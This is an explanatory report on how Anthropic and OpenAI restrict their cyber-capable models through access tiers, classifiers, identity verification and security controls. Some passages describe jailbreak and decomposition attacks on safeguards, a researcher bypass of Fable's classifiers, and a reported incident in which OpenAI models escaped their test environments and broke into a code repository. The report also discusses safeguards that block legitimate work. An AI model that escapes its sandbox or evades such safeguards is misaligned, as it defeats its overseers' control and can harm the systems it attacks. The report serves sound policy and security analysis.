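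The argument for admitting Linux or Apple before a bank is strong, because their patches reach everyone who uses their software. The argument for admitting one bank before another is much weaker, because JPMorganChase can secure its own systems with Mythos without making a competitor's any safer. It might share what it learns, and Reuters reported that the large American banks were telling smaller ones about the weaknesses they found, but they were not obliged to pass on everything.

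Admitting every bank at once would create more accounts that somebody could steal or abuse, and the theft of one could bring day a forward for everybody. Justin Beals, who founded the security company Strike Graph, supports a controlled rollout but points out that approved organisations themselves become attractive targets. He told SiliconANGLE for *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) that selection alone is not enough, and that he wants continuous checks on those organisations and more openness about the programme.

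### What excluded organisations said

Some banks without access asked in April whether JPMorganChase had received an unfair advantage, a source told Reuters for the CNA report. The source expected the banks to take the matter to the US Treasury. JPMorganChase declined to comment, and Anthropic and the Treasury did not immediately respond.

Europeans had more reason to complain, because senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access. Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic* reported on April 21 that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, had called for all institutions to get Mythos, both to keep competition fair and to prevent misuse. Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, disagreed about the timing. He told journalists that everyone was trying to get in, "but I also think it's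 right that access is limited for now". His view carries some weight because Deutsche Bank was, as far as anyone knew, among those waiting.

Regulators could be left without access to a model even after warning others about it. In April the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos. According to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), the Fed then went at least three months without access, while other institutions used the time to start patching. The Fed declined to comment, and by late July it was still unclear whether it had access. This mattered for the security of the Fed's own payment systems as well as for its supervision of banks.

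Anthropic's usual reply was that wider access was coming. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Pip White, Anthropic's head for northern Europe, said on April 16 that British institutions would get the model "in the next week". Five days later, unnamed sources predicted that banks elsewhere in Europe would follow within days or weeks. Yet on June 1 Dubois and Murgia knew of only one user outside the United States, the British government's AI Security Institute. Some British banks may have had access without saying so, but the lack of public confirmation after six weeks suggests that the expansion went more slowly than White had promised, or that Anthropic kept it unusually quiet.

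Anthropic also explained the delay in its June announcement. It accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but said it was not ready to release the model generally because neither it nor any other developer it knew of had built strong enough safeguards against misuse. In the meantime, it offered organisations without access advice on strengthening their defences and Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on a weaker public model. This answers the complaint that Anthropic was ignoring everyone else, but doesn't explain why some banks got access before others.

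### Cost

Admitted organisations still have to pay to use the model. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing partners and other participants. After using the credits, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the prices of Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best widely available model that spring. Anthropic did not publish how it divided the credits. Split evenly, the full $100 million would come to $2 million each for the first 50 or so organisations, or $500,000 each for the roughly 200 selected by June. At the later prices, $500,000 would buy 20 billion input tokens or 4 billion output tokens. A careful search of a large codebase can use a lot of both, because the model rereads files and tries many approaches that fail.

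Reuters identified cost as a barrier for smaller banks, and one of its sources said they also lack the processing power to use the model. That is puzzling, since Anthropic or a cloud company runs the model on its own processors. The source may have meant the computers needed for test copies of a bank's systems, or the staff and equipment needed to deal with the results. Mike Krieger, a leader at Anthropic, told Reuters that prices should be low enough to encourage use and high enough to fund the business.

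Volunteers who maintain open-source software are in a worse position than small banks, because their code may run everywhere without earning them any money. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations in April, and in August it announced a further $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. The August fund is starting with a few large grants, so most maintainers will not receive any of it soon. They can apply for Defense Access as individuals, but on Anthropic's Pro plan they have to buy credits to use the Mythos models.

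### Countries and owners

All 11 of Anthropic's named launch partners are based in the United States. The unnamed person who described the June expansion to the Financial Times listed 14 further countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. Adding the United States and Britain makes 16 countries, which is consistent with Anthropic's "more than 15". The list includes India and Switzerland, which are not formal American allies, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic said it intended to extend the programme much further.

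Some organisations cannot become customers. Anthropic doesn't sell its models in certain countries, including China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to businesses anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. A Singapore software firm majority-owned by a Chinese company is therefore excluded, even if its staff, servers and customers are all in Singapore.

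Anthropic's reason was that the law in countries such as China can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever they operate. The October factor about compelled access applies the same concern to individual applicants. An ownership threshold is easier to check than a government's influence, but it is cruder. A company that is 49% Chinese-owned passes even though it may still be under pressure, while one with a passive Chinese majority shareholder fails. An excluded company may also write software that American hospitals use. If its developers can't use Mythos, those hospitals have to wait for somebody else to find the flaws.

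## Access tiers and what each permits

In these programmes, an organisation's access tier determines which models it can use, which safeguards the provider relaxes for it, and sometimes how many of its staff the access covers. Anthropic mainly varies the safeguards around its models. OpenAI does this too, but also trains separate models for security work.

### How a tier changes what a customer gets

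On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names at the same price. Claude Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Mythos 5, which it released to Glasswing members.

The safeguards greatly affect some work but hardly affect the rest. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, Fable 5 made no progress when Anthropic set it to block flagged requests rather than pass them to Opus, though the testers did not try to evade the safeguards. But in early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to Opus, and Anthropic says Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in those sessions.

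Anthropic has continued to release Fable and Mythos models in pairs. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 became generally available in September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair on November 9. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

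A provider can relax classifiers quickly and for one customer at a time. The model may still refuse because of its training, so OpenAI also offers the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber. But according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to block particularly risky requests, so customers can't use it to find weak points in the production systems an organisation relies on day to day.

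Further training can change a model's skill as well as its willingness to comply. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on November 5, introduces a model trained to look for exploitable flaws, confirm that they are real, and stay within the limits its users set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying CyberScoop, quotes OpenAI's claim that the model beats the flagship GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". The training included a simulation of a summer incident in which earlier OpenAI models escaped their test environments and broke into part of a large online code repository. A classifier can block a particular request, but a model that works alone for hours also has to recognise which machines it may access.

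Finally, a provider can leave the model unchanged and limit who can use it or the settings through which they access it. This leaves fewer accounts for a thief to steal and fewer people for the provider to watch, but it doesn't reduce the damage one approved person could do.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's rules of October 6, 2026, which it later amended to include Mythos 5.2, put the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models in all three tiers. The tiers differ only in their cybersecurity safeguards.

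| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building attack detection, sorting and validating vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test defences, imitation of known attackers, development of exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
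| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Anthropic enforces the user limits strictly. Every administrator in the organisation's developer console counts towards the limit, even those who do no testing. If an organisation with 75 approved testers adds one more administrator, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it is back within the limit. Only members of the team named in the organisation's application can join the two higher tiers.

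A tier is also narrower than it may sound. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that nobody can use it
- physical-world damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

Some of these bans affect legitimate testing. For example, a bank may authorise testers to check whether its website would survive a flood of traffic. Anthropic lists no exception for authorised tests, so the testers would need another tool for that part of the job. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still encounter refusals and blocks on permitted work.

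### OpenAI's tiers and models

Under the rules OpenAI published after releasing GPT-6 Cyber, standard access is enough for secure code review, patching and general defensive work. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for verified defenders who sort vulnerabilities, analyse malware or respond to incidents. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), exploit development and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals can apply for Blue. Red is for organisations, though OpenAI says some individuals have it as an exception.

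What a tier does depends on the model.

| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
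| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

An organisation with Daybreak Red gets GPT-5.6 Cyber automatically but needs further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. A few early customers also have GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI will remove from its API on February 1, 2027.

Daybreak Blue does less than its description suggests, because it changes nothing on OpenAI's flagship or on any of the newer Sol models. Some security researchers complained, in a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA, that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is partly fair for the most advanced requests, where Blue made almost no difference in OpenAI's test. It is weaker for routine defence, where GPT-6 Sol with reduced refusals may be more useful than anything an attacker can download. OpenAI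 says it is working on reduced refusals for Astra under Blue.

### Why approval alone changes nothing

After OpenAI approves a Daybreak customer, the access stays off until an owner of the customer's account turns it on for particular staff or for a particular API project. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, the account's default project is not eligible, so the owner needs to use another one, and the change can take 15 minutes to work.

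Customers who have been granted access must also select it when they make a request. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user switches Daybreak on before sending a request. Through the API, the tier named in the request has to suit the model, so a Red customer who wants fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol must ask for Blue. An incorrect setting can cause an ordinary refusal or an error, which a customer could easily mistake for a rejected application.

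Anthropic's process has fewer steps. On individual and small-team plans, access turns on automatically after approval. On larger plans, an administrator assigns a tier to a group of staff or a workspace, and individual requests need no further settings.

Both providers relax safeguards only for particular projects or workspaces. This is inconvenient, but it keeps the usual safeguards on an organisation's other uses of the model. Suppose a power company uses the same provider for its security team and for a chatbot that answers questions about bills. If approval applied to the whole account, a customer who tricked the chatbot into ignoring its instructions might get help with an exploit.

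### Four requests from a power company

The power company's security team asks both providers for help with four jobs: reviewing code it has written, confirming that a reported flaw is real, writing an exploit for a test that its management has authorised, and attacking a live system that controls part of the grid. The table shows what approval the team would need for each job. "Unclear" marks cases that the published rules do not settle.

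| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Review the company's own code | No tier needed | Standard access |
| Confirm that a reported flaw is real | Defense Access; unclear if this means writing a new exploit | Daybreak Blue for sorting reports and checking patches, Daybreak Red for validating an exploit; unclear in between |
| Write an exploit for an authorised test | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red, with another approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
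| Attack a live grid control system | Specialized Access; unclear what happens if the test could cause damage | Unclear |

Any customer can ask for code review. Confirming a flaw is harder to assign to a tier, because an engineer might do it by reading the code or by breaking in. Anthropic includes "vulnerability triage and validation" in Defense Access but puts exploit development in Red Team Access. A team that can confirm a flaw only by writing an exploit can't tell from the rules which tier it needs.

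OpenAI is more restrictive about exploit validation, which it puts in Daybreak Red. SiliconANGLE reported in August that Blue did not support determining whether a new vulnerability was exploitable. Yet OpenAI also lists "security finding validation" as part of ordinary secure software development, which standard access is supposed to serve. The hospital team in the earlier example, which wanted to test a flaw in its patient portal, would probably need Red from OpenAI but might need only Defense Access from Anthropic.

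Both providers permit the exploit for an authorised test. The main difference is that OpenAI reserves its strongest specialised model for Red customers with the additional approval, while Anthropic's Red Team customers can already use Mythos 5.2.

Live grid systems are the most difficult case. Anthropic lists power grids among the systems Specialized Access is for, and it expects applicants to explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. But its ban on physical-world damage has no stated exception, and a tester who probes live control equipment may accidentally cut off somebody's electricity. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the ban covers only intended damage or also tests that risk accidental damage.

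OpenAI permits work on systems that a customer owns or has explicit authority to test, which would seem to include the company's grid equipment. However, it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse to look for weak points in production systems. OpenAI has since announced a partnership with Dragos, an industrial security firm, and a $1 billion initiative for people who protect critical infrastructure, but neither clarifies whether the company may use the model on its live equipment. The company would be wise to build and test a replica of the control system, which fits OpenAI's description of controlled work in authorised environments and would not endanger anyone's power supply.

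### Life-sciences access

Anthropic's cyber programme keeps the biology safeguards on in every tier, so approval for hacking work does not extend to biology. Researchers apply for biological capabilities through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on. A model called "Mythos" may therefore still have some safeguards.

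Biology has a dual-use problem similar to the one in cybersecurity. Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a simple virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same ability.

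### How often the safeguards are wrong

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and it gave Fable 5 a much larger one than any earlier launch had.

In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify vulnerabilities it should have declined to look for. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

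The published numbers do not measure how much legitimate security work the safeguards block. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and it covers all users, including those who never mention security. If 40 of every 1,000 sessions involved security work, the safeguards could interrupt all 40 and still trigger in less than 5% of sessions.

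Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 makes about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than Fable 5.1 did. That is a real improvement if it holds outside early testing, but the claim doesn't include Fable 5.1's rate of unnecessary blocks. A user who lost 10% of legitimate requests with Fable 5.1 would now lose about 4.5%, while one who lost 1% would now lose about 0.45%.

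More evidence exists about misuse that gets through Fable's safeguards, but it all comes from tests. Hackers invited by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Fable also refused every single-message harmful request from one outside partner, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Real attackers also have more time than testers and can spread a task over many messages.

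Neither company's access rules include figures for how often approved customers' legitimate work is blocked or their misuse is missed. OpenAI reported a 95% completion rate for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but that figure doesn't measure how often an approved customer's request served a crime. That is hard to measure, because an evaluator who has only the text can't tell a security tester from a criminal.

### The case for tying permissions to verified users

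Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that safety systems which read only the request must make arbitrary choices. His example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, or someone trying to make a virus that evades the immune system. Asking users to explain their purpose doesn't settle the matter, because a malicious user can invent an explanation. A provider learns more from evidence that is hard to fake, such as an identity document, a university affiliation or a government certificate.

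A simple calculation illustrates the point. Let p be the chance that a request comes from someone who would misuse the answer, H the harm if that person gets it, and B the benefit if a legitimate user gets it. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

If the harm from misuse is 1,000 times the benefit of legitimate use, the provider should answer only when the chance of misuse is below about 0.1%. If 1% of anonymous people who ask for an exploit are criminals, the provider should refuse them. If verification lowers that figure to 0.01%, it should answer. These numbers are invented, but they show why a provider might answer a verified user and refuse an anonymous one who makes the same request. A provider might refuse even verified users if the harm were 100,000 times the benefit, because a 0.01% chance of misuse would then be too high.

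Wybitul proposes that experts divide sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what verification each requires. Basic biology would need none, instructions for gene editing might need an identity check, and detailed questions about viral surface proteins might need a biosafety certificate. A classifier would categorise each answer as the model wrote it, and the system would check whether the user had permission for that category. If the classifier was unsure, the system could let the answer through with extra logging instead of refusing.

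Wybitul's scheme would also hinder decomposition attacks, in which someone breaks a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones. A filter that checks each question separately will probably allow them all, but the scheme would require a credential for the sensitive ones, however the attacker phrased them.

He estimates the burden of verification with a deliberately crude case. If a provider required it for every question about pathogens, 0.85% of all queries would meet extra friction, not much more than the roughly 0.5% that an existing classifier system refuses by mistake. Identity services charge less than $2 per user. As with Fable's 5%, though, the burden would be uneven, with almost all of that 0.85% falling on biologists and doctors.

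Wybitul considers three ways of building such a system. First, a provider could train separate models. These would be hard to attack if the ordinary one lacked the restricted knowledge, but he thinks maintaining dozens of them would be impractical. Second, it could store each kind of restricted knowledge in its own module inside one model, so that anyone who kept the module switched off to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge. Nobody has shown that this works. Third, it could put classifiers around one model, which is easy to deploy but can be bypassed when the classifier is less capable than the model it checks. Anthropic's pairing of Fable and Mythos resembles the third approach. OpenAI combines classifiers with a few specialised models, which avoids the problem of maintaining dozens.

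Wybitul's case is strongest for requests that providers already refuse. If providers offer verification only for those requests, legitimate users lose nothing, because they can either prove who they are or accept the refusal as before. Safety doesn't suffer as long as the checks keep out nearly all bad actors.

But the argument assumes that the provider will keep refusing the same things. Once experts have another way to get access, the provider has less reason to fix a filter that annoys them. Anthropic released Fable with its widest safety margin on the same day that it gave approved defenders access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable's other abilities quickly, so Mythos may have had nothing to do with the wide margin. Still, a student with no credentials gains nothing from a verified route, and is worse off if the public filter gets stricter because of it.

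Wybitul acknowledges other drawbacks. The system links real identities to what people ask, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Some countries don't issue the certificates that a provider might want, so he suggests manual approval for researchers there. Location already limits access, since OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

### The proportionate-access proposal

In June, Axios described selective access as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Toh and Jain's proposal to put regulators in charge would take much of that decision away from the companies. They argue that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more able to cause serious harm.

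One proposal divides AI systems into three tiers. AI for Learning would offer deliberately limited models that anyone could download or use anonymously. AI for Exploration would serve researchers and businesses, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with the model's capability. Only vetted organisations could use Full-Scale Frontier AI, through controlled access that records who used it and how.

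A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 for capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its purpose and safety record (S). The highest rating would decide the tier:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A modestly capable model that could run for long periods and act on its owner's behalf might go into the top tier because of its autonomy alone. A system with a good safety record would get the widest access its tier allows. Toh and Jain want independent evaluators to certify the ratings, because developers who rate themselves face no check and because laws change slowly.

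The rule would give odd results for some of the models in this section. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying capabilities, so both would presumably go into the top tier. Because a model's highest rating sets its tier, strong safeguards could not move Fable to a lower one. The public would lose access to a model that millions might want for ordinary programming, unless the regulator measured its capabilities with the classifiers on. Anthropic's approach is more precise here because it restricts only the dangerous tasks.

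The proposal also applies the top tier to any operational use in fields such as aviation and critical infrastructure. Read literally, this would put a small model that predicts power-line faults under the same rules as Mythos. Toh and Jain specify that permitted access must fall as risk rises, but they leave the regulator to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two regulators could follow the principle and reach very different decisions about the same hospital's access.

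Toh and Jain accept that their system would concentrate capability in fewer hands and would depend on evaluation methods that are still immature. They also expect that some weights will leak and that developers in some countries will publish theirs anyway. Defenders without top-tier access could then face attackers using models outside the system. Researchers have made much the same complaint about Daybreak Blue.

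## Verification and security conditions

Before giving an organisation access to a model that can write exploits, a provider needs to know whether the organisation is who it claims to be, whether its work is legitimate, and whether it can keep its access from being stolen or shared. Anthropic's early October 2026 rules for the Cyber Verification Program list similar factors: the organisation's work, its security controls, and Anthropic's ability to verify its identity.

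An applicant can satisfy the provider on two of these and fail on the third. An impostor who copies a hospital's registration number can describe legitimate work at an organisation that exists. A company that sells spyware to criminals may have genuine papers and excellent security. A real hospital doing legitimate defensive work may let its staff share a password, and a thief who learns it gets the same access to the model as the hospital.

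### A water utility's application

Suppose a mid-sized water utility has four security staff who want Claude to analyse malicious software from an office computer and check reported flaws in the billing system. Both tasks fall under Defense Access, the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers. The staff plan to use the model through the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for API customers.

Under Anthropic's rules as of early December 2026, an administrator of the utility's Console account has to submit the application, and the utility may submit only one. She should use an account with the utility's own email domain. The approval won't cover any Claude subscription the utility's office staff have, because Anthropic treats the two accounts as separate organisations.

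The administrator signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal, chooses business verification, and enters the utility's legal name, address and registration number. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, she also needs her own physical passport, driving licence or national identity card (photocopies and digital IDs don't count), and a phone in case the system asks for a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't store copies. A blurry photo or a mistyped registration number can make the check fail, but she can try again.

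This is reasonable evidence that the utility exists and that the administrator is a real person, but weaker evidence that she acts for the utility. Registration details are often public, so an impostor could enter them alongside a genuine passport. The work email address helps because an outsider can't easily get one, but anyone who has broken into an employee's mailbox can use that employee's address.

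Next she describes the team's work and formally states that the utility has the required security controls. Anthropic's instructions don't mention any inspection of the utility's systems. Until December 15, 2026, Defense Access requires two controls: multi-factor authentication, which means signing in with more than a password, and replacement of API keys at least every seven days. She accepts the terms and submits the application, which she can't edit afterwards. If Anthropic refuses, the utility can apply again after seven days.

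If Anthropic approves, the administrator still has to assign the access. The Console doesn't allow Defense Access in the account's default workspace, so she creates a new one, adds the four security staff and turns it on there. The workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. If it permits API keys that last a year, for instance, nobody gets the relaxed safeguards until she changes that setting.

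### Evidence from red teams and testing firms

For Defense Access, the utility gives Anthropic little evidence about its work beyond a description. Red Team Access, which covers exploit development, demands much more. Suppose the utility sets up its own team to attack its systems with permission. Anthropic asks such an in-house red team for:

- proof that the organisation has a security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (the result of an outside audit) or a scheme that has paid outside researchers for reporting flaws for at least 12 months
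- the team's name, its leader and its approximate size
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- evidence of skill, which can be professional certifications, published work or a redacted report of an internal test

As a critical infrastructure operator, the utility can use a security obligation that applies to its sector as proof of its programme, but it must also supply its listing in the sector's registry.

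If the utility relies on outside testers instead, the testing firm has to apply. An established firm needs one proof in its own name, such as accreditation from a body like CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

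Anthropic prefers evidence it can check without relying on the applicant, such as an entry in a public registry. It says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

Much of this evidence concerns skill and reputation, which only indirectly indicate what someone will do with the model. A CVE credit shows that a firm found a flaw and that somebody reported it, but a criminal could earn one too. A year of trading with real clients is harder to fake, though an intelligence service could set up a company and wait. Some honest firms will also find the requirements harder to meet than others. A tester who works alone for small businesses doesn't have a second certified tester, so without one of the stronger proofs she would have to settle for Defense Access.

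### How the security controls work

An organisation can pass these checks and still be easy to steal from. Attackers commonly get in by phishing, which means sending an employee to a fake sign-in page and collecting what the employee types. A code sent by text message offers limited protection, because the employee may type it into the fake page too, and the attacker can use it on the real site seconds later.

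Phishing-resistant methods tie each sign-in to the website's address. When an employee registers a security key, the key creates a secret number that it never reveals. At each sign-in, the website sends a random challenge, and the key uses the secret to sign both the challenge and the address the browser is visiting. A signature made for a fake address doesn't work on the real site, so an attacker can't use it to sign in. Microsoft's *Meet multifactor authentication requirements of memorandum 22-09* lists smart cards, Windows Hello for Business and FIDO2 security keys among the acceptable methods, and says that the American cybersecurity agency CISA considers FIDO2 keys the gold standard. None of these methods stops malicious software that takes over the computer after the employee has signed in.

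Programs that call the model can't tap a security key, so they have traditionally used API keys, long strings of characters that work for anyone who has them. Developers sometimes accidentally publish these in their code. If a key lasts seven days and a thief steals it at a random moment, they have three and a half days on average to use it.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a replacement in which the customer's own identity system, often part of the cloud service where the program runs, issues a signed statement identifying the program that is asking for access. Anthropic checks the signature and the customer's rules, then returns a temporary token. The token lasts an hour by default, but the customer can set any limit from one minute to a day. By default, Anthropic also rejects reused signed statements that carry a unique identifier. A thief who copies an hour-long token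 at a random moment has about 30 minutes on average to use it. But a thief who controls the customer's identity system can keep requesting new tokens, and Anthropic warns that the method is only as strong as that system.

Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) adds that each program can have its own identity and activity record. If the water utility's malware scanner starts sending odd requests, the security team can trace them to the scanner and shut off only that identity. If the programs all shared a single key, the team would have to work out which one had sent the requests.

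From December 15, 2026, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant sign-in and no longer allows static or long-lived API keys. The water utility must give its staff security keys or something equivalent, and change any program that still uses such an API key. This will be easy if it already runs its programs on a large cloud service, and harder if it relies on an old script that only its author understands. Not every existing customer has to meet the new conditions at once, because Anthropic's early October rules let organisations already in the program keep their old terms, including the old security requirements, for the access they already had.

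Anthropic's rules on API keys for the higher tiers are inconsistent. In its preparation list for Red Team Access, Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they replace keys every seven days, but in its Console setup instructions it requires keys to be turned off altogether for that tier. A Console customer should plan for the stricter rule, because a workspace won't work until it meets the Console's requirements.

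Red Team and Specialized Access add a requirement that employees use company accounts on devices the organisation controls, so that it can install security updates and erase lost laptops. Specialized Access also requires malware protection on those devices and single sign-on, which lets staff reach many services through one employer-run account. When somebody leaves, the employer can end their access to all of those services by closing that account.

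Outbound network controls limit which outside addresses a machine may contact. They make it harder for malicious software that has copied a credential or a finished exploit to send it to the attacker. They can also stop a program from attacking a computer outside the authorised test if the model gives it a mistaken command.

Background checks address the risk that an employee will abuse legitimate access. They can reveal a past conviction or a false employment history, but they can't identify someone who will later commit a first offence or be blackmailed by a criminal gang.

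User limits reduce the number of people who could make a mistake or turn dishonest. If each account independently had a 1% chance of compromise in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be 53% with the 75 users Red Team Access allows and 22% with the 25 users Specialized Access allows. The 1% is an invented figure, and attacks on colleagues in one company are rarely independent.

The table shows which controls the provider enforces and which it takes on trust.

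| Control | Where it applies | Attested or enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Anthropic's Red Team and Specialized Access; Defense Access from December 15, 2026 | Attested |
| Limits on API keys | All three Anthropic tiers | Attested; the Console also enforces them |
| Company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Anthropic's Red Team and Specialized Access | Attested |
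| Single sign-on | Anthropic's Specialized Access; OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Attested to Anthropic; OpenAI tells customers to enforce it on their accounts |
| User limits | Anthropic's Red Team and Specialized Access | Enforced |
| Approved internet addresses | GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API, by default | Enforced |
| Hardware security key | OpenAI's individual Daybreak Blue users | Enforced |

Anthropic's Console may check more of these controls than its instructions mention. But a provider that receives only requests can't tell whether the person sending them has passed a background check, so it has to take some controls on trust. An attestation still has some value, because a customer that made a false one has little ground for complaint if the provider cuts off its access.

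### OpenAI's hardware-key rule

OpenAI's sign-in rules are strictest for individuals, who have no employer to manage their devices. Since October 1, 2026, the deadline for existing users, its Daybreak Blue tier for defensive work has required individual users to have a physical FIDO2 security key. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords, sign-in codes sent by email or text, and ordinary recovery by email.

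A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager also resists phishing, but it doesn't satisfy the rule. Such passkeys often sync between devices, so someone could copy one to a buyer's phone. The secret in a qualifying hardware key can't leave the key. When a user registers a hardware key, OpenAI checks signed information about its model so it can reject unsuitable products.

Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* claims that the requirement disrupts criminals who create, validate and resell accounts in bulk. Yubico makes hardware keys and stands to gain from the requirement, but the reasoning is sound for bulk resale, since posting hundreds of physical keys costs more than emailing passwords. The requirement does less to stop a single dishonest researcher, who can lend a key to a friend or sign in and let the friend use the computer.

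The rule also makes mistakes harder to recover from. A user who loses every key can start recovery with a saved code but must wait 48 hours to complete it. A user who has also lost the recovery codes may never get the account back, and OpenAI's support staff can't override this. Someone who turns off Advanced Account Security can lose Daybreak approval and must then verify their identity again.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in an intake form, and Persona then emails the organisation's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI also reviews the organisation's eligibility and suitability itself before deciding on an access level. Anthropic uses Persona too, so a forged business record that deceives Persona might help an impostor with both companies, although each also makes its own assessment.

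### An invented screening example

Anthropic's and OpenAI's access rules don't include error rates for their screening, so these numbers are invented. Suppose 10,000 organisations and individuals apply, 1% of them are malicious, and the checks stop 95% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuse 10% of the honest ones.

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 100 | 9,900 |
| Refused | 95 | 990 |
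| Admitted | 5 | 8,910 |

Let m be the malicious share of applicants, s the share of malicious applicants that the checks stop, and f the share of honest applicants that they refuse. The malicious share of those admitted is

m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)(1 − f)] = 0.0005 / 0.8915 ≈ 0.056%

Screening has reduced the malicious share of users from one in 100 to about one in 1,780. At that share, the expected benefit of answering a request outweighs the expected harm if misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as legitimate use does good, but not if it does 10,000 times as much. This assumes that malicious users each send as many requests as other users, and they may send far more.

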